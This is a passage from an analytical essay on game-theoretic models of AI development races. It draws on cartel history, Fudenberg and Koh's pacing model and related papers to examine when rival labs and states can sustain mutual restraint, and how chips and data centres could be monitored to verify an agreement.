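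δ depends more on the chance that the dealings will end than on interest rates. A company that discounts money at 20 per cent a year, and puts the chance that somebody will win the race outright at 10 per cent each quarter, has a quarterly δ of about 0.86. The trigger can restrain that company up to a w of about 0.82. If the chance rises to 50 per cent a quarter, δ falls to about 0.48 and the trigger fails above a w of 0.49.

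### Last rounds and decisive wins

If both developers know which round will be the last, a spoiler with w above 1/4 will race in it, since its partner will have no later chance to retaliate. Both can foresee this, so the threat of racing in the last round deters nobody in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues state the general result that a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times has only one equilibrium, defection throughout, while patient players can sustain cooperation if the game has no known end. Developers with w below 1/4 avoid this problem because mutual restraint is an equilibrium for them even in the last round. A pause with a fixed expiry date is therefore safest among parties that can sustain restraint without the threat of retaliation.

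People rarely reason back that far. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, the groups that could talk kept sabotage low until the final round. But businesses do notice when a partner can no longer retaliate. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, recount how the American company Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain regions to the German bromine cartel. War then stopped the Germans from exporting, and as soon as Dow realised they could not punish it, it began selling bromides there.

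A decisive technical lead could protect a defector in the same way. Abraham and colleagues study this in a repeated version of their game between two countries. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect returns from lesser AI. The game ends when AGI arrives, with the same prizes A and B and shared harm c as in the one-round game. If p is close to 1, a grim trigger sustains mutual caution as long as mutual caution yields higher interim returns than mutual acceleration.

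If those interim returns do not depend on pace, the trigger works when c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B), where x is the slower country's chance of being first. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 1/4, as before, keeping both countries cautious in a single encounter took an expected harm above 20. In the repeated game with p = 0.9, an expected harm above 2 is enough, because the defector gains an edge for only one round before the other country accelerates too, and from then on both are certain to face the harm when AGI comes. Even a spoiler that counts the whole of its rival's prize as its own loss (w = 1) needs an expected harm of only 4, provided that it does not count its rival's harm in a shared disaster as its own gain.

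This result is encouraging, but in the model a country's chance of being first in any round depends only on the pace both countries choose in that round, so a defector's head start disappears as soon as the other side responds. The model also keeps p constant, and Abraham and colleagues suggest letting it vary in later work. If AGI becomes more likely each year, the required harm rises back towards 20, so two countries might keep a pact easily for years and abandon it when they think AGI is close.

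### Why a short race defeats reciprocity

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, assume that a small head start can decide the outcome. Their model comes from evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more, with occasional errors, rather than work out the best strategy in advance. Pairs of developers from a population of 100 race through W steps towards a final prize, collecting smaller benefits on the way. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff at every step to take precautions. An unsafe one skips them and moves s times as fast, but if it never takes precautions it suffers a disaster with probability q. Monitors may also expose it at any step, and it then earns nothing from that step.

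Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start with precautions and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. This last strategy is called tit for tat, and it is more forgiving than the grim trigger.

Reciprocity does well in a long race. With a million steps, the final prize matters little compared with the benefits along the way, and a conditionally safe developer loses ground only once before it starts to copy an unsafe rival. Conditional safety outperformed unconditional safety when monitoring was weak. Han and colleagues conclude that little outside enforcement is needed in this case, although always-unsafe developers still made up 13 or 20 per cent of the population, depending on the strength of monitoring, when q was 75 per cent.

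Reciprocity fails in a race of 100 steps with a prize of 10,000 and benefits of only 4 per step. A conditionally safe developer falls behind by taking precautions in the first round and never catches up. With s = 1.5 and q again at 75 per cent, developers who were always unsafe made up 81 per cent of the population, even though everyone would have done better if all had been safe.

Two thresholds explain the result. When two safe developers meet, each expects half the prize. When two unsafe developers meet, each also expects half, but gets it s times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − q. The population is therefore better off safe if q exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent at s = 1.5. But safety spreads only if safe developers do better than unsafe ones across both kinds of opponent. A safe developer expects half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one.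 An unsafe developer expects half against another unsafe developer and all of it against a safe one, which is three times as much in total before adjusting for speed and disaster. Safety therefore spreads only if q exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 per cent at the same s. When q is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers copy one another and become unsafe, although they would all do better if they were all safe.

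Han and colleagues do not include rivalry. If each developer judged its success by its own payoff minus w times its opponent's, the upper threshold would become 1 − (1 − w)/((3 + w)s). At w = 0.5 it rises from 78 to 90 per cent, so rivalry widens the range in which developers race against their common interest. Having more competitors also widens it, because at least one of them is more likely to be unsafe and win. Han and colleagues call for outside rewards and sanctions in a short race, and warn that announcing that AGI is imminent may itself make developers less careful.

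The two models differ mainly in how long a lead lasts. Abraham and colleagues assume that a country that responds one round late can still compete on equal terms, while Han and colleagues assume that it loses the prize. If AI systems speed up the building of their successors, an early lead may grow, which would make Han and colleagues' assumption more accurate. Abraham and colleagues' assumption will be more accurate if competitors can quickly copy one another's advances.

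Role-playing games provide a little evidence on this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a tabletop game in which players run governments and AI companies. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, which suggests that small leads did not always decide the outcome. But the designers wrote the rules for technical progress, so this result is better evidence of what they expected than of how the world works. The players' own choices are somewhat better evidence. Even after agreeing to slow down, they struggled to trust one another and often deceived one another.

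### False alarms and punishments that hurt the punisher

A trigger strategy also assumes that each party can see what the other did. Suppose that in each round, with probability ε, one developer wrongly concludes that its partner has raced. Under a grim trigger, a single mistake ends the agreement for good, and the condition for keeping it becomes δ(1 − ε) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). False alarms have the same effect on this condition as impatience. If δ is 0.9, a spoiler with w = 0.75 will stay in only if ε is at most 11 per cent. If ε is 5 per cent, the agreement lasts 20 rounds on average even if nobody breaks it.

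*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) used this problem to explain price wars. The members of a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, can see the market price but not how much the others sell. When the price drops, they cannot tell whether a partner has secretly sold more or customers have bought less. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, they respond to any sharp drop with a price war and later return to high prices. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war starts with a fall in demand. The members still have to fight these wars, because cheating would become profitable if they forgave every drop. Economists had previously tended to follow George Stigler, who argued in 1964 that price wars broke out when secret cheating destroyed a cartel.

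These forgiving wars are less wasteful than a grim trigger, but they still hurt the innocent, and rivalry makes the imbalance worse. A partner with w = 0 loses 2 in every round of mutual racing. A spoiler with w = 0.9 feels a loss of only 0.2, so its partner gives up ten units for each unit of punishment the spoiler feels. The partner's threat is credible, because racing against a racer earns it 2 and restraint earns it nothing. But if the spoiler proposes a fresh start after a few rounds, the partner has far more reason to accept, and a spoiler that expects this has less reason to fear retaliation.

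A payment from the offender to the victim avoids the imbalance. A fine of f counts as a loss of f(1 + w) to a spoiler, which loses f itself and also dislikes its partner's gain of f. If w = 0.75 and there is no discounting, a fine of about 1.14 cancels the gain from a breach that would otherwise take four rounds of racing to punish.

The spoiler still has to agree to pay the fine. If refusing would only end the agreement, the spoiler will pay a fine large enough to deter it only if it is so patient that the grim trigger would have deterred it anyway. Fines then spare the victim a war but don't deter more determined spoilers. They could deter them if members deposited the money in advance with an outsider who could hand it over after a breach.

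### What keeps cartels together

Rivals in cartels have long restrained one another without help from courts. Each member gains if all hold back their sales, but gains more if it alone sells extra. Even where cartels were legal, their members often could not enforce the contracts in court.

Levenstein and Suslow put the average life of a cartel at about five years, but many collapse within a year, many last from five to ten, and some last for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, and found an average life of 8.1 years and a median of 7. These figures probably make cartels look more durable than they are, since prosecutors are less likely to catch the briefest ones, and some cartel agreements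 remain in place with little effect on prices.

Cheating is not the main cause of cartel break-ups. Across 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries, it ended only three. New competitors ended just over a third, disputes over terms and shares about a quarter, and war or legal action about a quarter. In broader samples, cheating or internal conflict accounts for between 24 and 59 per cent of break-ups, but these figures include open quarrels as well as secret cheating.

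Price wars also do less to hold cartels together than Green and Porter's theory suggests. The American sugar refiners who belonged to the Sugar Institute usually ignored a member's violation or matched it, without returning to full competition. Bromine producers negotiated a payment from the violator. Among the 81 convicted cartels, almost all threatened retaliation, but only 19 per cent carried it out. Levenstein and Suslow found that the cartels that did retaliate were significantly more likely to collapse on their own, without the authorities intervening.

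This does not prove that punishment destroys cartels, because members who disagree about prices or shares are more likely both to punish one another and to break up. Levenstein and Suslow think that many of the cartels that used punishment had such disagreements. Still, it would be unwise to count on actual retaliation to repair an agreement.

About a third of the cartels had a compensation plan, and these were significantly less likely to break up on their own. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that was selling more than its quota had to slow its sales and, if it finished the year well over, buy vitamins from the others to make up their shortfall. Such a rule corrects excess sales without anyone having to decide whether they came from cheating or luck. The plans may not be what made these cartels last, since members who trust each other enough to agree on compensation might have stayed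 together anyway. Four-fifths of the cartels also exchanged figures on sales, production and prices.

Cartels also improve with practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894, and the cartel that succeeded it in 1906 lasted 50 years. An early failure is therefore poor evidence that rivals can never restrain one another.

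The evidence on patience broadly fits the formula. A cartel was more likely to break up if one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments and so needed cash at once. Market interest rates made no difference among the 81 international cartels. However, *Price Fixing Hits Home*, which covers more than 500 cartels that the American government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, reports more break-ups when real interest rates were high.

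A failing member can also lead its healthier partners to break an agreement. Levenstein and Suslow cite a model by Fershtman and Pakes (2000) in which a firm that is likely to leave the market has little to fear from later punishment. Its stronger rivals know this and want it gone sooner, so they cut prices to push it out. An AI company running out of money could endanger an agreement for both reasons, even if all the members had wanted restraint when it was strong.

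Agreements are easier to enforce among cartel members than among AI developers. A firm that sells too much citric acid this year usually leaves its partners able to respond next year, and most of its breach shows up in sales figures. Few cartel members stand to gain something that could end the competition altogether.

### When spoilers control the punishment

In a group of three or more, ending all cooperation punishes the members who cooperated as well as those who didn't. Members may do better to penalise only the offender, and experiments show that many people will pay to do so. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money. Every unit a student contributed to a joint project paid 0.4 units to each member, including the contributor, so it benefited the group but left the contributor 0.6 units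 worse off. In one version, students could also see what the others had contributed and pay 1 unit to take 3 away from any of them.

Contributions rose over six rounds when students could punish each other and fell when they could not. Students never met the same person twice, so punishers could not benefit if the offender later behaved better. In about three-quarters of the punishments, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. This is encouraging for dealing with free-riders, because angry contributors will punish them even at a loss.

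*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 16 groups of participants around the world, this time keeping the same four people together for ten rounds. In some places, students often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. With punishment available, average contributions reached about 18 units out of 20 in Boston but stayed below 6 in Athens. Students punished cooperators more often where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak, and some of this punishment looked like revenge by low contributors for penalties they had received.

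A spoiler also has a calculated reason to punish cooperators. As with sabotage of a single rival, the gain shrinks as the group grows. Paying 1 to take 3 from a sole partner benefits a spoiler whenever w exceeds 1/3, whether or not the partner has done anything wrong. In a group of three, w has to exceed 2/3. In a group of four, even a spoiler with w = 1 only breaks even, so this kind of rivalry alone cannot explain the results in Athens. But a low contributor that punishes its critics may also deter them from punishing it again, which would make the attack worth more to it than the immediate damage.

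Suppose an AI agreement let any member suspend a partner's access to a shared computing centre on suspicion of secret training. A spoiler could accuse the most capable member, which would struggle to prove that it had not trained a model elsewhere. If the accusation failed, the spoiler could claim it had made an honest mistake. Fines paid to the accuser would increase the temptation, because a spoiler values a payment of f at f(1 + w) whether it receives or pays it.

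Some cartels dealt with this by reviewing complaints before punishing anyone. The Sugar Institute acted as a court in which an accused refiner could try to prove its innocence with facts or argument. In the graphite electrode cartel, a member accused of cheating had to give up sales elsewhere only if the cartel established that it had cheated. A spoiler can still complain under such rules, but it has to convince the others before its target is punished.

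## When two rival firms facing a shared disaster will hold back

How well retaliation deters racing depends on what happens to the racer's lead. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the lead vanishes once the other side responds, while in Han and colleagues' short race, it decides who wins. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia University, studied when profit-seeking firms would slow AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. Their model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, falls between these two. The race between its two firms has no finish line, but a firm that gets ahead in secret can keep its lead after the other starts racing too.

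### A race against a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, and the firms cannot make it rise faster.

There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, at rate λ. This rate may be constant or rise with the leader's distance above the threshold. It depends only on the leader, so a second firm close behind adds no danger.

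A firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns e^(αA − βA′), so its profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profit at rate r, which must exceed α − β. Each firm cares only about its own profit, so it places no value on its rival's losses in themselves and ignores the disaster's harm to the public. Firms that counted the public's losses would hold back more readily.

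The safest way for the firms to keep developing is for both to move at speed g and stay exactly on the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If each firm's starting profit is set to 1, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) to each firm. Racing forever is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ) if the risk above the threshold is constant. The firms grow faster when they race, but the risk acts like an extra discount on their future profits.

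### Three levels of risk

A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up profit growth, by an amount that depends on its rival. If both slow down, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. If the leader slows while its follower stays at full speed, the leader gives up (1 − g)α. Either way, a firm that slows escapes the risk λ. Comparing λ with these two amounts gives Fudenberg and Koh's main result.

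With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. In the table, r = 3 and risk is constant. The fifth column is for the case where the follower is too far behind to catch up.

| Risk λ | Chance of disaster within one time unit of racing | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, follower races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.333 | Pacing or racing |
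| 1.2 | 70% | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Pacing |

At a risk of 0.3, each firm does better when both race than when both pace, even though racing forever at a constant risk is certain to end in disaster. This is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms would prefer mutual restraint but each would gain by cheating. The people who would want an agreement are those whom the disaster would harm and who have no share in the profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium at this risk. To rule out every pattern except constant racing, they also need r + λ to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), but in this example r + λ is 3.3 and the threshold is 5.

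At 0.9 the firms are in a stag hunt. Both would rather pace together than race each other, but a leader whose rival will race anyway does better to race as well. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their remarks fit this middle range of risk, if they described their companies' interests accurately.

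At 1.2 the leader would slow down even if its follower never did. This rules out racing because Fudenberg and Koh require a strategy to make sense from every position the firms could reach, including those where one firm is ahead. Two firms that are exactly level could still keep each other racing, since neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

The width of the middle range is (1 − g)β. If a rival's progress did no harm (β = 0), the two cutoffs would coincide and a firm could always choose without knowing what its rival would do. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. With g = 0.9 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the risk of 0.3 that led both firms to race before is now high enough for both to pace.

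That improvement depends on the danger reaching full strength as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If λ instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because the racers don't get as far ahead. With the same α, β and r, and a risk equal to k times the distance, racing remains an equilibrium for any k up to 4, however close g comes to 1. Safety research alone may therefore not remove the bad equilibrium, although it never makes pacing harder to sustain.

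Firms can also cooperate in ways that benefit them but endanger the public. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms are patient enough, with r + λ below α and λ in the middle range, there is an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns racing, each waiting while the other races. Both get higher payoffs than they would from pacing, but everyone is exposed to the disaster.

### Starting out too far ahead

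The three ranges describe firms that begin on the threshold. Firms that begin above it remain in danger while they pause, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that existing systems keep posing a risk until safety catches up. If the wait is too long, even firms that follow the pacing strategy give up and race. With constant risk and the numbers above, two firms level with each other will pause only if they are within 0.06 of the threshold at a risk of 0.9, or within 0.09 at a risk of 1.2. A racing firm would pull 0.06 further ahead of the moving threshold in about an eighth of a time unit.

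Fudenberg and Koh assumed the opposite in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), in which the danger comes from pushing the technology into unknown territory. A firm that stops can keep earning from what it has built without further risk, so a pause makes sense however advanced the firms are. This difference matters a great deal in practice, because people who call for a pause to let safety research catch up are presumably worried that AI is already ahead of it. If today's systems are the hazard, a pause has to be short or companies will lose interest. Stopping does not become less attractive while firms delay an agreement if the hazard is building the next system.

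### Why a leader may wait for its follower

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader decides whether to hold back and let that happen. Holding back seems strange for a rival, since the leader loses profit with every step the follower takes.

Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, at a risk of 0.9. If it paces and the follower also paces once they are level, the leader's profits are worth 0.370 times its current profit. If it races to preserve its lead, they are worth 0.345 times its current profit. Pacing loses the lead but gains a safe future, and the follower can race to catch up without making anyone less safe because it is still below the threshold. The follower also has no reason to go slowly, since a wider gap would make the leader less willing to pace.

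But if the leader expects the follower to keep racing after catching up, waiting and then resuming the race is worth only 0.340, slightly less than racing at once. The leader's willingness to slow down therefore depends on what it expects to happen once the two firms are level.

A large lead also ends the waiting. With constant risk, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better to race forever, because the safe future in which both firms pace is too far off. But at a risk of 1.2, the leader on the threshold would wait however large its lead.

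### How much delay restraint can survive

AI companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn about them late. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, the model is invisible to the rival, earns no money and poses no danger. Both firms follow a grim trigger strategy, which means they pace until they see a breach and then race forever.

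A firm that breaks the agreement can race for L time units before its rival responds, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. It keeps that lead through the race that follows. With constant risk, the breach is worth

1/a − e^(−aL)(1/a − 1/b).

Here a = r − α + βg + λ applies while the rival is still pacing, and b = r − α + β + λ applies once both are racing. When the delay L is zero, the expression equals 1/b, the value of mutual racing. As L grows, it approaches 1/a, the value of racing against a rival that never notices.

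For α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, r = 3 and λ = 0.9, mutual racing is worth 0.345, pacing 0.400 and racing unnoticed 0.417. The breach becomes worthwhile when L exceeds about 0.61. This threshold and the other worked values for delay follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas but do not appear in their paper.

The tolerable delay in detection rises sharply with the risk, from 0.09 at a risk of 0.6 to 0.20 at 0.7 and 0.35 at 0.8. Once the risk reaches 1.0, firms hold back however long the delay, because even a firm that would never be caught does not want to race. Below 0.5, firms race even if detection is immediate. Faster detection can therefore prevent a race when firms think the risk is moderate, but not when they think it is slight.

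These delays are in the model's own time units, which don't correspond to months. A delay of 0.61 lets a secret racer build a lead that would raise its profit by 84 per cent over what it would have earned by pacing. If a time unit were a year, a discount rate of r = 3 would make profit a year away worth only a twentieth of profit today, and most companies are more patient than that. Halving r to 1.5 raises the tolerable delay to 1.41. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

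Slow news causes a different problem in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is irreversible. A firm that stops has to wait, with its technology frozen, until its rival notices and stops too. If the news travels too slowly, there is never a good time to stop first, and it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. Faster news rules this out but tempts each firm to stop second, once it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Firms that can slow down gradually and speed up again, as in the later paper, have less to lose by going first.

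### When rivalry helps restraint

In this model, restraint is least fragile where a rival's progress hurts most, the opposite of what one would expect. Raising β from 0.5 to 1.5, with everything else unchanged, lengthens the tolerable delay from 0.40 to 0.68 time units and lowers the risk needed for pacing from 0.75 to 0.25.

A firm that secretly races gains from its own growth. Until its rival finds out, the rival keeps moving at speed g, as it would if the agreement had held, so it does the same harm in both cases and β does not affect the comparison. β matters only once the rival finds out and starts to race, so a larger β increases the punishment for racing without changing the temptation.

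The rivalry weight w did the reverse in the simple game: it made racing alone more attractive and mutual racing less painful. Fudenberg and Koh leave w out, but it can be added to their model by subtracting w times the rival's profits from each firm's own. With β at 1, a w of 0.1 then cuts the tolerable delay from 0.61 to at most 0.38. A w of 0.25 cuts it to 0.21 and a w of 0.5 to 0.09. (These figures count everything the rival loses as a gain, including what it loses in the disaster. A party that feared the disaster on both firms' behalf would be easier to restrain.)

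In conversation, either β or w could be called "rivalry", but β measures how much a competitor's better product hurts a firm's sales, while w measures how much the firm wants the competitor to do badly.

Even without w, the result depends on holding α fixed while β rises. In many markets they rise together, because a firm competing for the same customers as its rival gains by being better for the same reason that it loses when the rival is better. In an example from *Racing to Ruin*, firms share a prize according to how far apart their products are. The risk starts at 0.2 and grows by 40 per cent per unit of technology, compounded continuously, while the prize grows by 30 per cent. The firms stop at a technology level of 1.0 if the prize is always split evenly, but if the split depends moderately on who is ahead (a sensitivity of 1), they may go on to 3.5, where the risk reaches 0.8.

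The tolerable delay changes in the same way. The table compares the case in which only β changes with one in which α stays 1 above β, so that the value of mutual progress stays the same and only the competition intensifies.

| β | Tolerable delay, α fixed at 2 | Tolerable delay, α = β + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | any delay |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

Whether rivalry helps or hurts therefore depends on whether it adds to the reward for getting ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model it adds nothing, by assumption. It adds a good deal when the parties enjoy each other's losses or compete for a fixed pool of customers. Frontier AI companies sell similar services to many of the same businesses, so their situation looks closer to the right-hand column than the middle one, though nobody seems to have estimated α and β for them.

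### What rivals should know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger, a result the abstract calls surprising. It counts against the idea that firms do best when they know as much as possible about each other, which would seem to follow if secrecy lets firms gain from breaches.

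*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes the model. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The enmity e measures how bad a rival's safe win is compared with a disaster.

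When all capabilities are public, the strongest team takes just enough care to stay in front. If it leads by Δ, it chooses a safety of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is one-third, so disaster follows two times in three. If neither team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety of one-half, and disaster follows half the time. The gap is wider with e = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 42 per cent if capabilities are public and zero if neither team knows its own. A team that discovers a rival right behind it drops nearly all its precautions, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has to allow for the chance that it would have won without dropping them.

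Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study the same question for states building a dangerous military technology and get a less one-sided answer. Revealing capabilities makes the states compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory.

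These results don't contradict Fudenberg and Koh's, because they concern a different kind of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see what the other does and respond. Knowing how strong a rival is may tempt a firm to race, but when each firm can see whether the other has kept the agreement, both have a reason not to. An inspector who reports only that a firm is within the agreed limits would show that it is complying while revealing little about its strength, although if every firm is known to be pressing against a limit, that limit also indicates something about how strong they are.

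In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. A spoiler with a w close to 1 would behave in much the same way. If firms think a crazy rival is likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. In this range, better transparency can make things worse before it makes them better, because faster news lets each firm wait to see the other stop first. When trust is high, the chance that two sensible firms race forever becomes very small.

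In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity never makes the race safer, whereas the effect of more information varies. Enmity resembles w more than β because it raises the stakes of winning. Bova and colleagues examine a way to lower it. Under a windfall clause, every developer promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which leaves less for the winner to gain over the losers. Suppose the two teams with e = 1 each pledge half, and regard the donations as only a fifth as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity falls to 0.56 and the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 45 per cent. Bova and colleagues recognise that a company rich enough to owe the money may also be powerful enough to avoid paying.

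### Sabotage and newcomers

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, β is positive, so each firm earns more when the other is less capable, even though it places no value on the other's losses in themselves. Each firm therefore has a reason to weaken its rival, but it can do so only by influencing how fast the rival chooses to develop. It cannot poach staff, corrupt data or steal a model.

The omission matters because a higher β, meaning more harm from a rival's progress, makes a firm more afraid of an open race but also more eager to sabotage the rival. Suppose two firms are pacing together at a risk of 0.9 when one secretly destroys 0.2 units of the other's capability, and the victim blames bad luck and races to catch up. With α fixed at 2, the saboteur's future profits rise by 4 per cent if β is 0.5, by 8 per cent if it is 1 and by 13 per cent if it is 1.5.

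Sabotage can also end restraint without anyone detecting a breach. When β is 1, a leader more than 0.29 ahead would rather race forever than wait. A firm that gains such a lead through sabotage therefore no longer has a reason to keep the agreement, even if its rival is still willing to.

The main model also has exactly two firms, and nobody else can enter. A third firm that raced past the others would set the level of danger by itself, and the first two would gain no safety by staying behind it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent when capabilities are public and μ and e are both 1. *Racing to Ruin* extends one result to larger groups. If every firm is rational, knows that the others are, and sees immediately when another stops, the technology goes no further than it would with two firms, because each firm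 that stops can count on the rest to follow. This result fails if there is even one firm that the others cannot watch or do not believe to be rational.

Both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold lies. They agree on how dangerous the technology is, as do the countries in Abraham and colleagues' game. If one firm put the risk at 0.3 and the other at 0.9, the first would race even if it were sure the second would pace.

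## Detecting a breach before it pays

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold each other back even if news of a breach arrives late, as long as the delay is short enough. Real companies and states need a way to get that news. Verification means checking that the parties do what they agreed, without taking their word for it. It only has to expose a breach early enough for the others to respond before the defector gains a decisive lead.

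### How much detection is enough

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple test of whether an agreement is stable. Two states each get 1 while they keep an agreement to develop AI cautiously. If either breaks it, both race. With probability d the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets 0. If the first state to defect would win with probability q, barring catastrophe, it does better to keep the agreement as long as

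W(1 − d)q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to set W at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, which makes the agreement stable if q is below 0.74. If W is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, and d has to rise to about a third to restore it to 0.74. They write that the agreement is stable whatever q is once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/W, but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. The two formulas agree when W is 2. For a state that values victory at 5, 1/W gives a threshold of 20 per cent, but under the inequality the state would hold back regardless of q only if d exceeded 80 per cent.

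Detection lowers q, the defector's chance of winning. Suppose a defector is certain to win if nobody catches it in time, and has an even chance if somebody does. If c is the chance of catching it in time, q equals 1 − c/2, so c has to be above 52 per cent, and higher still for a spoiler. The table adds the rivalry weight w to Aarne and Petrie's model, with W at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent. The last two columns convert c into a monthly chance of detection, for breaches that take six or three months to produce a decisive lead.

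| w | Highest tolerable q | Chance of catching a breach in time | Monthly chance, six-month breach | Monthly chance, three-month breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 52% | 11% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 71% | 19% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 84% | 26% | 46% |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 93% | 36% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | certain | certain |

Fairly weak monitoring can therefore deter a party with little rivalry, provided that a breach takes a while to give it an advantage. Combining weak methods also helps if they fail independently. Two methods that each have a 15 per cent chance of exposing a breach in a given month together have a 28 per cent chance, which is enough to deter a party with a w of 0.5 if a breach takes six months to produce a decisive lead. If faster AI progress cuts that to three months, the same two methods fall well short.

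These figures are probably too optimistic in one respect, because Aarne and Petrie treat defeat as no better than catastrophe, while conceding that most states would rather lose to a rival than perish. A state that dreads defeat less than they assume also has less to fear from racing.

### Counting chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and chips are easier to count than ideas. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide monitoring chips into tracking new ones, finding existing undeclared ones, and making sure that those in declared data centres are used only for permitted work.

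New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could track each chip from a handful of factories to the data centre that installs it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today.

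Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research organisation Epoch AI has located the data centres that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government could find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

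Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, so a defector could spread its work across several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that developers can train one model on scattered clusters and that better algorithms get more out of each chip. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of the system to fail as dangerous models need less computing power.

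For now, the gap in satellite coverage may not matter much. A site at the 10-megawatt limit would hold about 0.05% of the world's frontier chips. A company training there would probably need a long time to build a decisive lead, even if its rivals had stopped training altogether, so other detection methods would have time to work.

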